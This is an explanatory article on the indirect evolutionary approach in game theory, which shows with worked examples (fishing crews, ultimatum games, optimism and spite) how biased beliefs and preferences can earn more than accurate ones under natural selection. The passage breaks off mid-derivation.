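# Why biased perceptions can survive natural selection in games: the indirect evolutionary approach

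## What does it mean for selection to act on perceptions instead of actions?

The indirect evolutionary approach is a method in economic theory for studying how preferences and beliefs evolve. Its models describe a population of agents who interact and earn something real, such as offspring, food or money. The kinds of agent that earn more become more common. Each agent inherits a way of judging its situation and chooses its actions based on that judgement. It may, for example, care about its neighbour's income or overrate its own skill. Selection therefore affects actions only through the wants and beliefs that produce them. The economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari founded the approach in 1992 with a model of costly retaliation. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) showed in *What to maximize if you must* that in almost every game with smoothly variable actions, some distortion of what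 an agent thinks it earns will raise what it really earns.

That result collides with an argument that economists had long used to justify treating firms and people as accurate maximisers.

### The argument from competition

Textbook economics assumes that a firm maximises its profit. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) conceded that this assumption gives a manager no guidance under uncertainty, because each course of action has a range of possible outcomes and the ranges overlap. But the market selects firms by their results, whatever their managers intended. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight. In the economy, Alchian argued, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation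 to mutation, and positive profit to natural selection.

Readers often credit Alchian with a stronger claim than he made. A firm survives by making some profit, which requires it only to be better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if every runner is loafing. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, trace how others argued from survival to profit maximisation. Stephen Enke argued in 1951 that where firms compete actively, the survivors will be those that have come close to maximising profit, by luck or by skill. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that, given natural selection, economists could accept profit maximisation largely because it sums up the conditions for survival. Firms would behave as if they maximised profit, and economists would not need to ask how. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a historical study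 of Alchian's article, evolutionary economists still claim it as a founding text, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of maximisation.

A similar argument applies to beliefs. Traders who forecast badly should lose their money to traders who forecast well. Blume and Easley report that this holds if traders can buy and sell claims on every possible future, they are equally patient, and the economy neither grows without limit nor shrinks toward nothing. A trader who wrongly believes some futures are impossible sells his claims on them, and has nothing if one of them arrives. The argument can fail when some claims cannot be traded, and it is weaker still for firms. A firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends pays out so much that a run of losses will eventually bankrupt it.

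In all these cases, the agent faces a market price, and its trading partners don't adjust to what kind of agent it is. The criticism by Heifetz and colleagues concerns situations in which others do adjust.

### Games, replies and stability

Economists call such a situation a game. A game consists of players, the actions each can take, and a payoff for each player that depends on what all of them do. Suppose two crews fish the same lake. Each decides how many hours a day to fish, and each crew's hourly catch, in kilos, is 12 minus the total hours both crews fish. A crew that fishes x hours while the other fishes y hours catches (12 − x − y)x kilos.

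A best reply is the action that earns a player the most, given what the other player does. If the other crew fishes y hours, a crew's best reply is to fish (12 − y)/2 hours. For example, the best reply to six hours is three, which brings in 9 kilos, while two or four hours would bring in 8. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's action is a best reply to the others' actions, so nobody gains by changing alone. The crews are in equilibrium when each fishes four hours. Each then lands 16 kilos, and a crew that switched to three or five hours would land 15.

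Both crews would land more, 18 kilos each, if they spent three hours each instead of four. But neither would keep to three hours, because the best reply to three hours is four and a half. The problem arises because every hour one crew adds takes a kilo off each hour the other spends. This effect of one player's action on another player's payoff is called an externality. The crews' hours are also strategic substitutes, meaning that when one crew does more, the other's best reply is to do less. Efforts are strategic complements when the opposite holds, as when two musicians rehearse a duet and each gets more out of practising the more the other practises.

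Evolutionary game theory applied these ideas to biology, where the players are animals and the payoffs are offspring. In the Hawk-Dove game, two animals meet over food worth 4. Two doves share it and get 2 each. A hawk takes all 4 from a dove. Two hawks fight, and their injuries leave each with −1. A population of doves is not evolutionarily stable, because a few hawks could enter, earn 4 where the doves earn 2, and spread. Hawks stop spreading when they make up two thirds of the population, because beyond that point they meet other hawks so often that they earn less than doves.

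### Two stages in place of one

A hawk in this model fights whomever it meets. As Sandholm (2000), in *Preference Evolution, Two-Speed Dynamics, and Rapid Social Change*, describes the biological models, the animals carry a strategy in their genes, and selection acts on the strategy directly. The indirect evolutionary approach puts a decision in between. It separates an agent's material payoff, which is what the agent really earns, from its perceived payoff, which is what it believes or feels it earns and tries to maximise. Heifetz and colleagues write the perceived payoff U of an agent i that faces an opponent j as

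U(xᵢ, xⱼ, τᵢ) = π(xᵢ, xⱼ) + B(xᵢ, xⱼ, τᵢ),

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the two actions, π is the material payoff and B is the disposition, a whole family of distortions. The number τᵢ is the agent's type, the degree to which it has the disposition. At τ = 0 the extra term vanishes and the agent maximises its material payoff. If B is τ times the opponent's material payoff, for example, an agent with a positive τ is an altruist and an agent with a negative τ is spiteful.

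Selection then works in this order:

1. Each agent comes into the world with a type, which it neither chooses nor revises.
2. Agents meet in pairs and play a Nash equilibrium of the game as they perceive it. Each maximises its own U, so their actions x̂ᵢ and x̂ⱼ depend on both types.
3. Each agent collects its material payoff at those actions, f(τᵢ, τⱼ) = π(x̂ᵢ, x̂ⱼ). The extra term B has shaped what the agents did but adds nothing to what they earn.
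4. Types with a higher average material payoff, taken over all the opponents they meet, grow faster than types with a lower one.

Any process that fits the last step counts as payoff-monotonic selection. Successful agents may have more children, who inherit or learn their parents' preferences, or other agents may copy how the successful ones decide. The same mathematics applies when successful types do not multiply but take part in a larger share of interactions.

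With the function f, we can skip the first game and study a second one, in which the types are the strategies and f gives the payoffs. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, call this the types game. Agents don't choose their types, but the payoffs in this game determine which types spread. To keep f well defined, they assume that each pair of types has exactly one equilibrium. If a pair had several, a type's earnings would depend on which one the agents played, and the model would need a further theory to predict which one.

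Evolutionary stability also applies to the types game, where a population of one type is stable if a few entrants of another type, including unbiased maximisers, cannot displace it. Heifetz and colleagues point out that selection might never lead to a stable population from an arbitrary starting mix, even though such a population would resist newcomers once it existed. They therefore track how the whole distribution of types changes over time and where it ends up.

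The second step also assumes that agents reach their equilibrium before the mix of types changes. Sandholm states this assumption explicitly and justifies it on the grounds that agents can change their behaviour quickly, while the distribution of preferences in a population changes only as new members replace old ones. In his model, behaviour adjusts instantly.

In the fishing example, the fast part might begin with one crew working eight hours, after which each crew replies to the other's last move. The hours run 8, 2, 5, 3.5, 4.25 and approach four. Heifetz and colleagues show that such a sequence always converges if a player's best reply changes by less than the opponent's action did (by some fixed margin). They offer this as a reason to expect equilibrium play even from agents who don't know each other's types at first. This reason seems stronger for partners who deal with each other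 repeatedly than for strangers who meet once.

Selection can continue after behaviour has settled. In Sandholm's model, an agent with a strong enough taste for an action keeps choosing it even if the alternative always earns more, so its behaviour is in equilibrium while its type becomes rarer. Because behaviour adjusts faster than preferences, it can also change suddenly. Where agents gain by doing what everybody else does, a slow change in preferences may remove the equilibrium a population has been playing, and a large part of the population must then switch actions at once.

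### A false belief and an odd taste can look the same

The extra term in the formula for U can represent either a mistake or a preference. In the lake example, suppose one crew has the disposition B = 2x, which adds 2 kilos of perceived payoff for every hour on the water. The crew might believe that the catch per hour is 14 minus the total hours, when it is actually 12 minus the total. Or it might know the true catch but enjoy being on the water, and value each hour's pleasure at 2 kilos of fish. In both cases it maximises (12 − x − y)x + 2x, so its best reply is (14 − y)/2.

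Both readings appear in the literature. Sandholm's agents have a bias in the second sense, a liking for one action that is added to that action's payoff. Heifetz and colleagues interpret a term τx in the first sense, as an over- or underestimate of the return to one's own effort, and use the altruist's term to represent a distorted desire. The two-stage scheme works the same way under either reading, as long as an agent's type stays fixed and only its actions and material payoff count.

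When its rival fishes four hours, the crew with the extra term fishes five, because it perceives a payoff of 25 from five hours and 24 from four. It lands 15 kilos, though it would have landed 16 in four hours. If the rival's hours were fixed, the disposition would only reduce the crew's catch, and selection should remove it. But a rival that knows it faces a crew set on fishing long hours has reason to change its own hours.

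### The power to bind oneself

The idea that people can profit from being visibly unable to act in their own interest is older than the evolutionary models. Heifetz and colleagues trace it to the economist Thomas Schelling. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Saying that he won't pay more achieves little, because the seller knows he would. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, more than it is worth to him, so his refusal is sincere and the seller must either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

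The buyer has gained by making one of his own options worse. The gain comes entirely from the seller's response, so the seller must know about the bet. If he doesn't, Schelling notes, the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing. The bet must also be hard to undo, because a seller who can find the third party might pay that person a modest sum to release the buyer.

A contract is only one way of being bound. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) remarks that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man. He concludes more generally that being rational is not always an advantage in a conflict, particularly for someone who cannot conceal it. A threat, for example, does not work on a person who cannot hear it or does not care about being hurt.

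Schelling's buyer plans his bet and understands its purpose. In the indirect evolutionary approach, an obstinate agent is obstinate by nature, without planning it or understanding what it achieves, and if obstinacy earns him more, it becomes more common. His earnings still depend on whom he meets. Schelling's seller might have bound himself first, to a price of $19,000, and if both sides have bound themselves to incompatible prices, there is no sale. Likewise, a disposition that does well against flexible opponents can do badly once most of the population shares it.

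## How did Güth and Yaari show that costly retaliation can spread?

Güth and Yaari's 1992 chapter, *Explaining Reciprocal Behavior in Simple Strategic Games*, studies retaliation that comes too late to prevent the harm. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, describes this as answering harm with harm. Natural selection should remove this behaviour, because retaliating always lowers an agent's earnings.

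Later authors describe the 1992 model as an ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount. In experiments, however, responders reject offers below 20 per cent, and proposers consistently offer 30 to 50 per cent, according to Berninghaus, Korth and Napel (2006) in *Reciprocity*. The results are much the same when the sum is several months' wages.

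In this game, the low offer is the harm, and the responder retaliates by refusing it. Refusing costs the proposer more than the responder, and it can't get the responder a better offer.

### The moves and the inherited parameter

The version below keeps this structure, but the amounts are illustrative and do not come from the 1992 chapter. Two agents meet to divide 10 euros, and a coin toss decides who proposes.

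1. The proposer offers either 5 euros or 2 euros and keeps the rest.
2. The responder sees the offer and accepts or refuses it. After a refusal both earn 0.

Each agent inherits a type τ, which measures in euros how much satisfaction it gets from refusing a low offer. Its perceived payoff is its material payoff, plus τ if it refuses an offer of 2 euros. Agents with τ = 0 are called opportunists, and those with τ = 3 are called retaliators.

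An agent's type affects how it responds to offers but not what it offers. Noeske (2011), in *A Dynamic Model of Reciprocity with Asymmetric Equilibrium Payoffs*, considers this a limitation of Güth and Yaari's model because their agents get no satisfaction from proposing a fair division themselves. The agents also know each other's types before they play.

### Solving the game from the end

Solving such a game starts with the last move. An opportunist who is offered 2 euros accepts, because refusing would earn nothing. A retaliator offered the same amount perceives a payoff of 2 from accepting and 3 from refusing, so it refuses and earns nothing. Both types accept 5 euros.

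The proposer can work this out. If it faces an opportunist, a low offer leaves it 8 euros and an even split leaves it 5, so it offers 2. If it faces a retaliator, a low offer leaves it nothing, so it offers 5. As responders, then, retaliators earn 5 euros and opportunists earn 2. Each agent proposes half the time, which gives these average earnings per meeting:

| Type of agent | Meets a retaliator | Meets an opportunist |
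|---|---|---|
| Retaliator | 5 | 6.5 |
| Opportunist | 3.5 | 5 |

For example, a retaliator matched with an opportunist earns 6.5 euros on average, because it keeps 8 when it proposes and receives 5 when the opportunist proposes.

This table is the types game. A retaliator earns 1.5 euros more than an opportunist would against the same opponent, whichever type that is, so retaliators multiply faster than opportunists in any mix of the two types and under any payoff-monotonic selection. If each type multiplies in proportion to its earnings, retaliators that start at 1 per cent of the population first exceed half of it in the seventeenth generation.

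Schelling's buyer and seller could lose the sale by each committing to a different price. Two retaliators always reach a deal, because the disposition is active only in the responder and the proposer always gives in to it. The population as a whole gains nothing from retaliation. Each pair still divides the same 10 euros, so average earnings are 5 euros whether everyone is an opportunist or everyone is a retaliator. Retaliators spread because they get a larger share from the proposers they meet than opportunists do.

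### The threat pays as long as nobody has to carry it out

Nobody refuses an offer during this process. A retaliator would lose 2 euros by refusing, but proposers who know its type never make an offer it would refuse. Its advantage comes entirely from the better offers that its disposition leads proposers to make.

Retaliation costs a responder money when proposers make mistakes. Suppose a proposer who faces a retaliator carelessly offers 2 euros with probability e. The retaliator refuses those offers, so it earns 5(1 − e) on average as a responder, while an opportunist still earns 2. With one careless offer in ten, the retaliator earns 4.5, still well ahead. The two types earn the same when e is 0.6, and above that retaliators die out. If proposers offered 2 euros to everyone, a retaliator would earn nothing as a responder and an opportunist would earn 2.

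Once τ is above 2, the strength of the desire to retaliate hardly matters. An agent with τ = 300 refuses the same offers as an agent with τ = 3, so it receives the same offers and earns the same income. Selection therefore depends only on whether τ is below or above 2, and a population of moderately vengeful agents could drift towards extreme vengefulness without losing any income.

In *From Teleology to Evolution*, Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt apply the same method to another disposition, keeping promises, using a game of trust. If the first player doesn't trust the second, the second earns 0. If the first player does, the second can exploit that trust and earn 1, or reward it and earn a smaller amount, r. Some agents have a conscience, which lowers their perceived payoff from exploitation. If r is 0.6, an agent whose conscience lowers that payoff by more than 0.4 will reward trust. When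 first players can see who has such a conscience, they trust only those agents, who then earn 0.6 while the others earn 0.

Here too, the disposition benefits its holder because of how others respond to it. But the trustworthy agent gives up 0.4 each time someone trusts it, whereas a retaliator whom proposers recognise gives up nothing.

### What the proposer has to know

The retaliator's advantage depends on the proposer recognising them as a retaliator. Torsell, in *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, calls this crucial to Güth and Yaari's result, and Noeske also attributes the retaliators' gain to observable types. Noeske cites the economist Robert Frank as a forerunner. Frank argued in the late 1980s that recognisable emotions can benefit the person who has them, because they change how other people act. A responder who reddens at a low offer would be showing such an emotion.

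In 1995, Güth extended the analysis and showed that mutants with an incentive to reciprocate have greater reproductive success. He allowed for both complete information, where each player knows whether the other has this incentive, and incomplete information, where players must act without knowing. He examined his other extensions of the model only for complete information.

In the example with 10 euros, suppose a proposer knows only that a share p of the population are retaliators. A low offer then earns the proposer 8(1 − p) euros on average, because retaliators refuse it, while an even split earns 5 euros. The low offer is better when p is below 3/8.

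If fewer than three in eight agents are retaliators, every responder is therefore offered 2 euros. Retaliators refuse and earn nothing, so their share of the population falls, and a small group of them can no longer invade a population of opportunists. If more than three in eight are retaliators, every responder is offered 5 euros. The two types then earn the same, because opportunists benefit from the retaliators' reputation. But an occasional careless offer of 2 euros costs a retaliator all 5 euros and an opportunist only 3, because the opportunist accepts it. In a large population, even a majority of retaliators would therefore slowly shrink.

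According to Torsell, Steffen Huck and Jörg Oechssler found that the punishment of low offers can persist when players know only how common each type is. Noeske adds that this result requires a small population. Güth, Kliemt and colleagues (2007), in *On the Coevolution of Retribution and Trustworthiness*, also assume that players know their own type and observe only the population shares of the others. They conclude that intrinsic motives to be trustworthy and to punish untrustworthiness support trade.

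Recognising types may also cost something. In the trust game of Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt, players can pay for a signal about their partner's conscience. A fully trustworthy population can't last if the signal is costly, because nobody would pay for it and an untrustworthy newcomer could exploit people undetected.

### One disposition, one game

Economists soon applied the method to other dispositions. Helmut Bester and Güth in 1998 and Alex Possajennikov in 2000 studied concern for an opponent's payoff, which can evolve into altruism or spite depending on whether the players' actions are strategic complements or substitutes. Levent Koçkesen, Efe Ok and Rajiv Sethi argued in 2000 that agents can gain a strategic advantage from caring how well they do compared with others, as people who care about status do. Further work studied envy, dislike of inequality, and kindness that depends on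 how kind the other person is.

Much of this research paired one disposition with one game or a narrow class of games, which invited the complaint that researchers had tailored each disposition to its setting. Güth came to share this criticism. In *Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games*, Gueth and Napel (2006) object that economists had studied the evolution of preferences in a highly artificial world containing a single game. They compare such results to a rare virus that takes over a monoculture but would have no chance in a natural ecosystem.

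The retaliator with τ = 3 is open to this objection. If the sum to divide is 20 euros and the low offer is 4, it perceives a higher payoff from accepting than from refusing, so proposers can treat it like an opportunist. If some proposers are instead too poor to offer more than 2 euros, the retaliator refuses them as well and loses 2 euros each time, while it gains 3 euros more than an opportunist from each proposer who can afford either offer. It therefore earns less than opportunists on average if more than three fifths of proposers are poor.

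Human responders seem to be more discriminating. Berninghaus, Korth and Napel describe an experiment in which responders rejected an offer of 20 per cent most often when the proposer could have offered half, and least often when the only alternative was to offer nothing.

Berninghaus, Korth and Napel respond to the complaint by giving each agent a single set of preferences for two games. Pairs sometimes play the ultimatum game and sometimes a dictator game, in which the responder must accept whatever the proposer gives. An agent may want to reciprocate kindness and unkindness, and may also care about equal outcomes for their own sake. Selection in this mixed environment favours a strong desire for reciprocity and little concern for equality as such. Reciprocity still earns better offers in the ultimatum game, but a proposer who cares about equality gives money away in the dictator game and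 gets nothing back.

Even when a model includes more games, its results still depend on the modeller's other choices. Torsell studies agents who each claim a share of a fixed stock and get nothing if their claims add up to more than the stock. Those who dislike inequality take over from any starting mix that contains them, but this result depends crucially on letting the agents learn how to bargain over repeated rounds. Most earlier work assumed that agents play an equilibrium from the start.

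The result also depends on which rival types the model allows. Suppose the proposer in the 10-euro game could offer any amount. A responder known to refuse anything below 5 euros would get 5, but one known to refuse anything below 9 would get 9, because the proposer prefers 1 euro to nothing. The two types would earn equal amounts as proposers, so the greedy type would displace the fair one. Fairness survives in models of this kind partly because they exclude the greedy type. Similarly, *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* shows that the preferences Bester and Güth, and also Possajennikov, had found to be stable are no longer the only evolutionarily stable types once agents committed to a fixed action can enter the population.

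## Why can an optimist earn more than an accurate rival?

The fishing crew that overestimated the value of each hour on the water by 2 kilos caught less because of its bias when its rival kept to four hours. But a rival that knows about the bias will cut its own hours. In equilibrium, the biased crew fishes 5⅓ hours and lands 17.8 kilos, while the accurate crew fishes 3⅓ hours and lands 11.1. Without the bias, the biased crew would have landed only 16 kilos.

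Heifetz and colleagues study a general version of this situation, in which the bias can have any size and either sign. They calculate which bias survives when all possible biases compete.

### Two agents who disagree about the return to effort

Two agents, i and j, each choose an action, such as an amount of effort or investment. Agent i's material payoff is

π = (α − b·xⱼ − xᵢ)xᵢ.

The term in brackets is the return on each unit of i's action. It starts at α, a positive number, and falls as i does more. The number b lies between −1 and 1 and measures how j's action affects i's return. If b is positive, each agent's effort hurts the other, and efforts are strategic substitutes. In the fishing example, α = 12 and b = 1, the upper end of b's range. If b is negative, each agent's effort helps the other, and efforts are strategic complements, as with the two musicians. If b is zero, neither agent's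 effort affects the other.

An agent of type τ believes that α is α + τ. A realist (τ = 0) estimates the return to its action correctly, an optimist (τ > 0) overestimates it, and a pessimist (τ < 0) underestimates it. The disposition is therefore B = τxᵢ, the same kind of extra term as the crew's 2x.

In this model, each agent knows what the other believes, but neither revises its own estimate in response. *The Evolution of Biased Perceptions* (Heifetz and Spiegel, 2001), a working paper built on the same example, explains that each agent regards its own estimate as sound and the other's as biased.

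An agent of type τᵢ maximises (α + τᵢ − b·xⱼ − xᵢ)xᵢ, so its best reply is

xᵢ = (α + τᵢ − b·xⱼ)/2.

Solving this together with the matching equation for j gives the equilibrium actions:

x̂ᵢ = [2(α + τᵢ) − b(α + τⱼ)]/(4 − b²).

An agent's own optimism always raises its action. The other agent's optimism lowers the agent's action when b is positive and raises it when b is negative.

The next step is to find what the agents really earn. The best-reply equation can be rearranged to show that the true return per unit of action, α − b·xⱼ − xᵢ, equals xᵢ − τᵢ. Multiplying by the action gives the material payoff in the types game:

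f(τᵢ, τⱼ) = x̂ᵢ(x̂ᵢ − τᵢ).

For a realist, this is simply the square of its action.

### When effort hurts the other agent

Suppose α = 1 and b = 1/2. Two realists each choose 0.4 and earn 0.16. Now let one of them be an optimist with τ = 0.053, who overestimates α by about 5 per cent. It chooses 0.428, and the realist cuts back to 0.393. Each type's earnings depend on whom it meets:

| Type of agent | Meets a realist | Meets an optimist |
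|---|---|---|
| Realist | 0.1600 | 0.1544 |
| Optimist | 0.1607 | 0.1551 |

Against either opponent, an optimist earns more than a realist would, so optimists spread in any mix of these two types.

Against a realist, the optimist gains more from its bias than it loses. If the realist stayed at 0.4, the optimist would earn 0.1592, which is 0.0008 less than it would earn by acting on the truth. This loss is the direct effect of the bias. The indirect effect is that the realist drops from 0.4 to 0.393, which adds 0.0015 to the optimist's earnings.

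The direct loss grows with the square of the bias, while the indirect gain grows roughly in proportion to it. A bias a tenth as large would reduce the loss to about a hundredth and the gain to about a tenth. If an agent overestimates α by more than 0.107, the loss exceeds the gain, and the agent earns less against a realist than another realist would. At τ = 0.2, it earns only 0.155.

Once everyone is an optimist, each agent earns 0.1551, less than the 0.16 each would earn if everyone were a realist. Two agents would earn the most together if both chose 0.333. Realists choose more than that because neither counts the harm it does to the other, and optimists choose even more, 0.421. But an agent that switched to realism would earn less still, because a realist facing an optimist earns only 0.1544.

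The advantage is also small, at less than half of one per cent of earnings. If each type multiplies in proportion to what it earns, optimists that start at 1 per cent of the population need more than 1,000 generations to reach half of it, whereas the retaliators in the bargaining game needed seventeen. Chance or some other effect of the same trait could easily outweigh such a weak pressure. The advantage is larger when each agent's actions have more effect on the other's earnings. With b = 1 or b = −1, the best bias raises an agent's earnings against a realist by 12.5 per cent.

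### When effort helps the other agent

With b = −1/2, the surviving type is an optimist with τ = 0.091. The earnings are now:

| Type of agent | Meets a realist | Meets an optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Realist | 0.444 | 0.461 |
| Optimist | 0.446 | 0.463 |

Optimists again earn more than realists against either opponent, but for a different reason. The optimist works harder, and because efforts are complements, the other agent does too, which raises the optimist's return.

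Optimists can spread even though the optimist in a mixed pair earns 0.446 and the realist earns 0.461. Selection compares agents that have the same opponents, and optimists earn more than realists against either type. Against a realist, an optimist earns 0.446 and a realist 0.444, while against an optimist they earn 0.463 and 0.461. The realist earns more in a mixed pair because its opponent is an optimist.

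This time the bias raises the population's payoffs. Two realists each choose 0.667, below the 1 that would be best for them jointly, because each ignores how its own action benefits the other. Two optimists each choose 0.727, which is somewhat closer to 1, and earn 0.463 each, compared with 0.444 for realists.

Selection depends only on what one type earns compared with another. Optimism therefore outcompetes accurate perception in both populations, although it leaves one worse off and the other better off.

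### How much optimism survives

To find the best type against a given opponent, we look for the τᵢ at which f stops rising. A one-unit rise in τᵢ raises the agent's action by 2/(4 − b²). Differentiating x̂ᵢ(x̂ᵢ − τᵢ) and setting the result to zero gives a simple condition:

τᵢ = b²x̂ᵢ/2.

The best bias is thus proportional to the action it leads to, and it is positive whatever the sign of b. In a population where everybody has the same type τ, everybody chooses (α + τ)/(2 + b). Putting this into the condition and solving for τ gives the type that is a best reply to itself:

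τ* = b²α/(4 + 2b − b²).

For α = 1, this is 0.25/4.75, or 0.053, when b = 1/2, and 0.25/2.75, or 0.091, when b = −1/2. It is zero only if b is zero, when no reply by the opponent could make up for the payoff lost through a mistake.

Complements support larger biases than substitutes do. Heifetz and Spiegel calculate that agents overestimate α by 20 per cent at b = 1 and by 100 per cent at b = −1. Complementary efforts drive each other up, so agents with the surviving type choose an action five times as large at b = −1 as at b = 1, and by the condition above, the best bias is also five times as large.

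Few agents spend all their time dealing with others who react to them. Heifetz and colleagues therefore let b be zero in a share ρ of interactions, where the agent in effect plays against nature and its bias can only cost it. The surviving type becomes

τ*(ρ) = 2(1 − ρ)b²α/(8 + 4b − 2b² − ρb³).

With α = 1 and b = 1/2, the surviving bias falls from 0.053 to 0.026 when half of all interactions are solitary, and to 0.005 when nine in ten are. It persists unless all interactions are solitary, because a small enough bias barely lowers payoffs in the solitary interactions and still raises them in the others. However, an agent with a bias of half a per cent would be hard to tell from a realist. The same formula applies if ρ is instead the share of meetings in which the agents cannot see each other's types.

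### An optimist acts like a player who moves first

The gain from optimism is the gain a player could get by committing to an action before its rival chooses. Take α = 1 and b = 1/2 again, and suppose that one realist can visibly fix its action x in advance. The other will then choose its best reply, (1 − x/2)/2. Knowing this, the first player expects to earn

(3/4 − 7x/8)x,

which is greatest at x = 3/7, or 0.4286. It earns 0.1607, and its rival chooses 0.393.

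Now suppose both move at the same time, but one is an optimist. The best type against a realist is τ = 0.0536, slightly higher than the type that survives in the long run. An agent of this type chooses 0.4286, its rival again chooses 0.393, and the optimist again earns 0.1607.

Economists call a player that commits first, and correctly foresees the reply, a Stackelberg leader. Heifetz and Spiegel show that in games of this kind, the best type always leads an agent to the point a Stackelberg leader would choose, which is the point on the rival's reply curve where the agent's own material payoff is highest. For example, a fishing crew that could commit to six hours would bring its rival down to three and land 18 kilos. A crew that believes the catch per hour starts at 15 kilos, when it really starts at 12, ends up fishing the same six hours.

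A leader must bind itself to six hours, because once the rival has settled on three, the leader would prefer four and a half. The optimistic crew isn't tempted to cut back, because it believes six hours is its best reply to three. This mistaken belief serves the same purpose as the enforceable bet that Schelling's buyer had to arrange.

When both agents are biased, each acts like a leader towards the other, although neither moves first. This is why two optimists earn less than two realists when each agent's effort hurts the other.

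### Why all the other types die out

Heifetz and colleagues prove that selection leads a population to τ* whenever the whole range of types is present at the start. This needs its own proof because it does not follow from τ* being the best reply to itself.

Their proof uses the idea of dominance. One type dominates another if it earns more against every possible opponent. Suppose that α = 1 and b = 1/2, and that types range from −0.5 to 0.5. The best reply to an opponent of type τⱼ is

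τᵢ = b²[(2 − b)α − bτⱼ]/[4(2 − b²)],

which here comes to 0.0536 − 0.0179τⱼ.

1. Against the most pessimistic opponent the best type is 0.0625, and against the most optimistic it is 0.0446. Earnings fall steadily as a type moves away from the best reply. Every type above 0.0625 therefore earns less than 0.0625 does, whoever the opponent is, and every type below 0.0446 earns less than 0.0446 does. Realists belong to this second group and are already dominated.
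2. Once the dominated types have become rare, nearly all opponents lie between 0.0446 and 0.0625. The best replies to these opponents lie between 0.0525 and 0.0528, so the types outside that narrower range now do worse than one of its ends against almost everyone they meet.
3. Each further round narrows the range again, and the only type that survives every round is τ*, about 0.0526.

The rounds are steps in the reasoning, and the population passes through them continuously. A type that dominates another earns more against everybody, so it always grows faster under payoff-monotonic selection, and the theorem's conditions keep the difference in growth rates above some fixed minimum. The ratio of the dominating type to the dominated one therefore increases exponentially, and the dominated type's share shrinks towards zero. The dominated type never disappears completely, but it soon has no noticeable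 effect on average earnings. The types that would be dominated without it then begin to shrink in the same way.

This argument holds for any selection process that is payoff-monotonic and whose growth rates respond smoothly to changes in the population. Larry Samuelson and Jianbo Zhang proved a similar theorem in 1992 for games with finitely many strategies. Heifetz and colleagues extended it to a continuous range because τ can take any value in an interval.

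The argument works only if, in the types game, an agent's earnings rise to a single peak as its own type varies, and its best type changes by less than the opponent's type does. In the linear example, the best type changes by at most a quarter as much. If successive rounds of elimination left a whole interval of types, the theorem would show only that types outside the interval die out. It also doesn't establish how quickly the population converges, and the figure of 1,000 generations suggests that convergence can be slow.

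### When optimism wins and when pessimism does

Whether selection leads to optimism or pessimism in other games depends on three quantities. Under the conditions just described, and provided that two realists would not be at the limit of their possible actions, Heifetz and colleagues show that the surviving type has the same sign as the product

(∂πᵢ/∂xⱼ) × (∂²πᵢ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ) × (∂²Bᵢ/∂xᵢ∂τᵢ),

calculated where two realists would be in equilibrium. The first factor is the externality, positive if j's action helps i. The second is positive for strategic complements and negative for substitutes. The third is positive if a higher type makes an agent do more.

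To see why the rule holds, suppose a realist becomes very slightly biased. The change in its own action barely affects its earnings, because it was already choosing the best action. Its earnings therefore change mainly because its rival acts differently. The second and third factors determine whether the rival does more or less, and the first determines whether that is good for the agent.

In the linear example, the externality is −b·xᵢ, the cross-derivative is −b, and optimism raises the action one for one before the rival responds. The product is b²xᵢ, which is positive unless b is zero. Selection favors optimism whenever b is nonzero because the externality and the strategic interaction both depend on b and always have the same sign. The published article prints the cross-derivative as b, but with that sign the rule would predict pessimism and contradict the rest of the article.

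In other familiar games, the two effects have opposite signs. In the model of public goods that Heifetz and Spiegel describe, one person's contribution helps the other but also reduces the other's reason to contribute. Suppose two neighbours spend x and y hours on a shared garden. Each gets a benefit of 12s − s² from the total s = x + y, and the cost of x hours of work is x². Two realists work two hours each and earn 28. A pessimist who undervalues each hour of their own work by 1 works only 1.67 hours. The realist neighbour partly compensates by working 2.17 hours, so the pessimist earns 28.5 and the realist earns 26.6. The realist would earn 27.2 as a pessimist, so pessimism spreads, and both neighbours end up with less than the 28 they started with.

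Pessimism is also an advantage in Heifetz and Spiegel's model of an arms race, where each country's weapons harm its rival and give the rival a reason to arm in return. A country that underrates the value of its own weapons builds fewer, so its rival has less reason to arm and builds fewer too.

Both groups of researchers offer their result as a possible explanation of why people are so often overconfident. Heifetz and Spiegel cite interviews with new entrepreneurs, over 80 per cent of whom put their own chance of success at 70 per cent or better. A third considered success certain. Yet the same people estimated the average chance for a business like theirs at 59 per cent. The sign rule predicts underconfidence wherever the public-goods pattern holds, which complicates this explanation. If people are equally confident in all their dealings, selection would produce overconfidence only if the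 dealings that reward it were frequent or important enough to outweigh the rest. Heifetz and Spiegel claim only to have found one possible source of optimism, and they acknowledge that real people differ in how optimistic they are, whereas everyone in their model ends up equally optimistic.

### The same game can select spite or altruism

In the second application, Heifetz and colleagues keep the material payoffs of the linear example and change the disposition. Agents now estimate α correctly but care about each other's earnings. The perceived payoff of agent i is πᵢ + τπⱼ, where τ runs from −1 (spite) to 1 (altruism). The agent's best reply becomes

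xᵢ = [α − b(1 + τᵢ)xⱼ]/2.

When b is positive, a spiteful agent does more than a realist would, because its effort hurts its rival. When b is negative, an altruist does more, because its effort helps. In either case the extra effort draws a favourable reply, and the surviving type is

τ* = −b/(2 + b).

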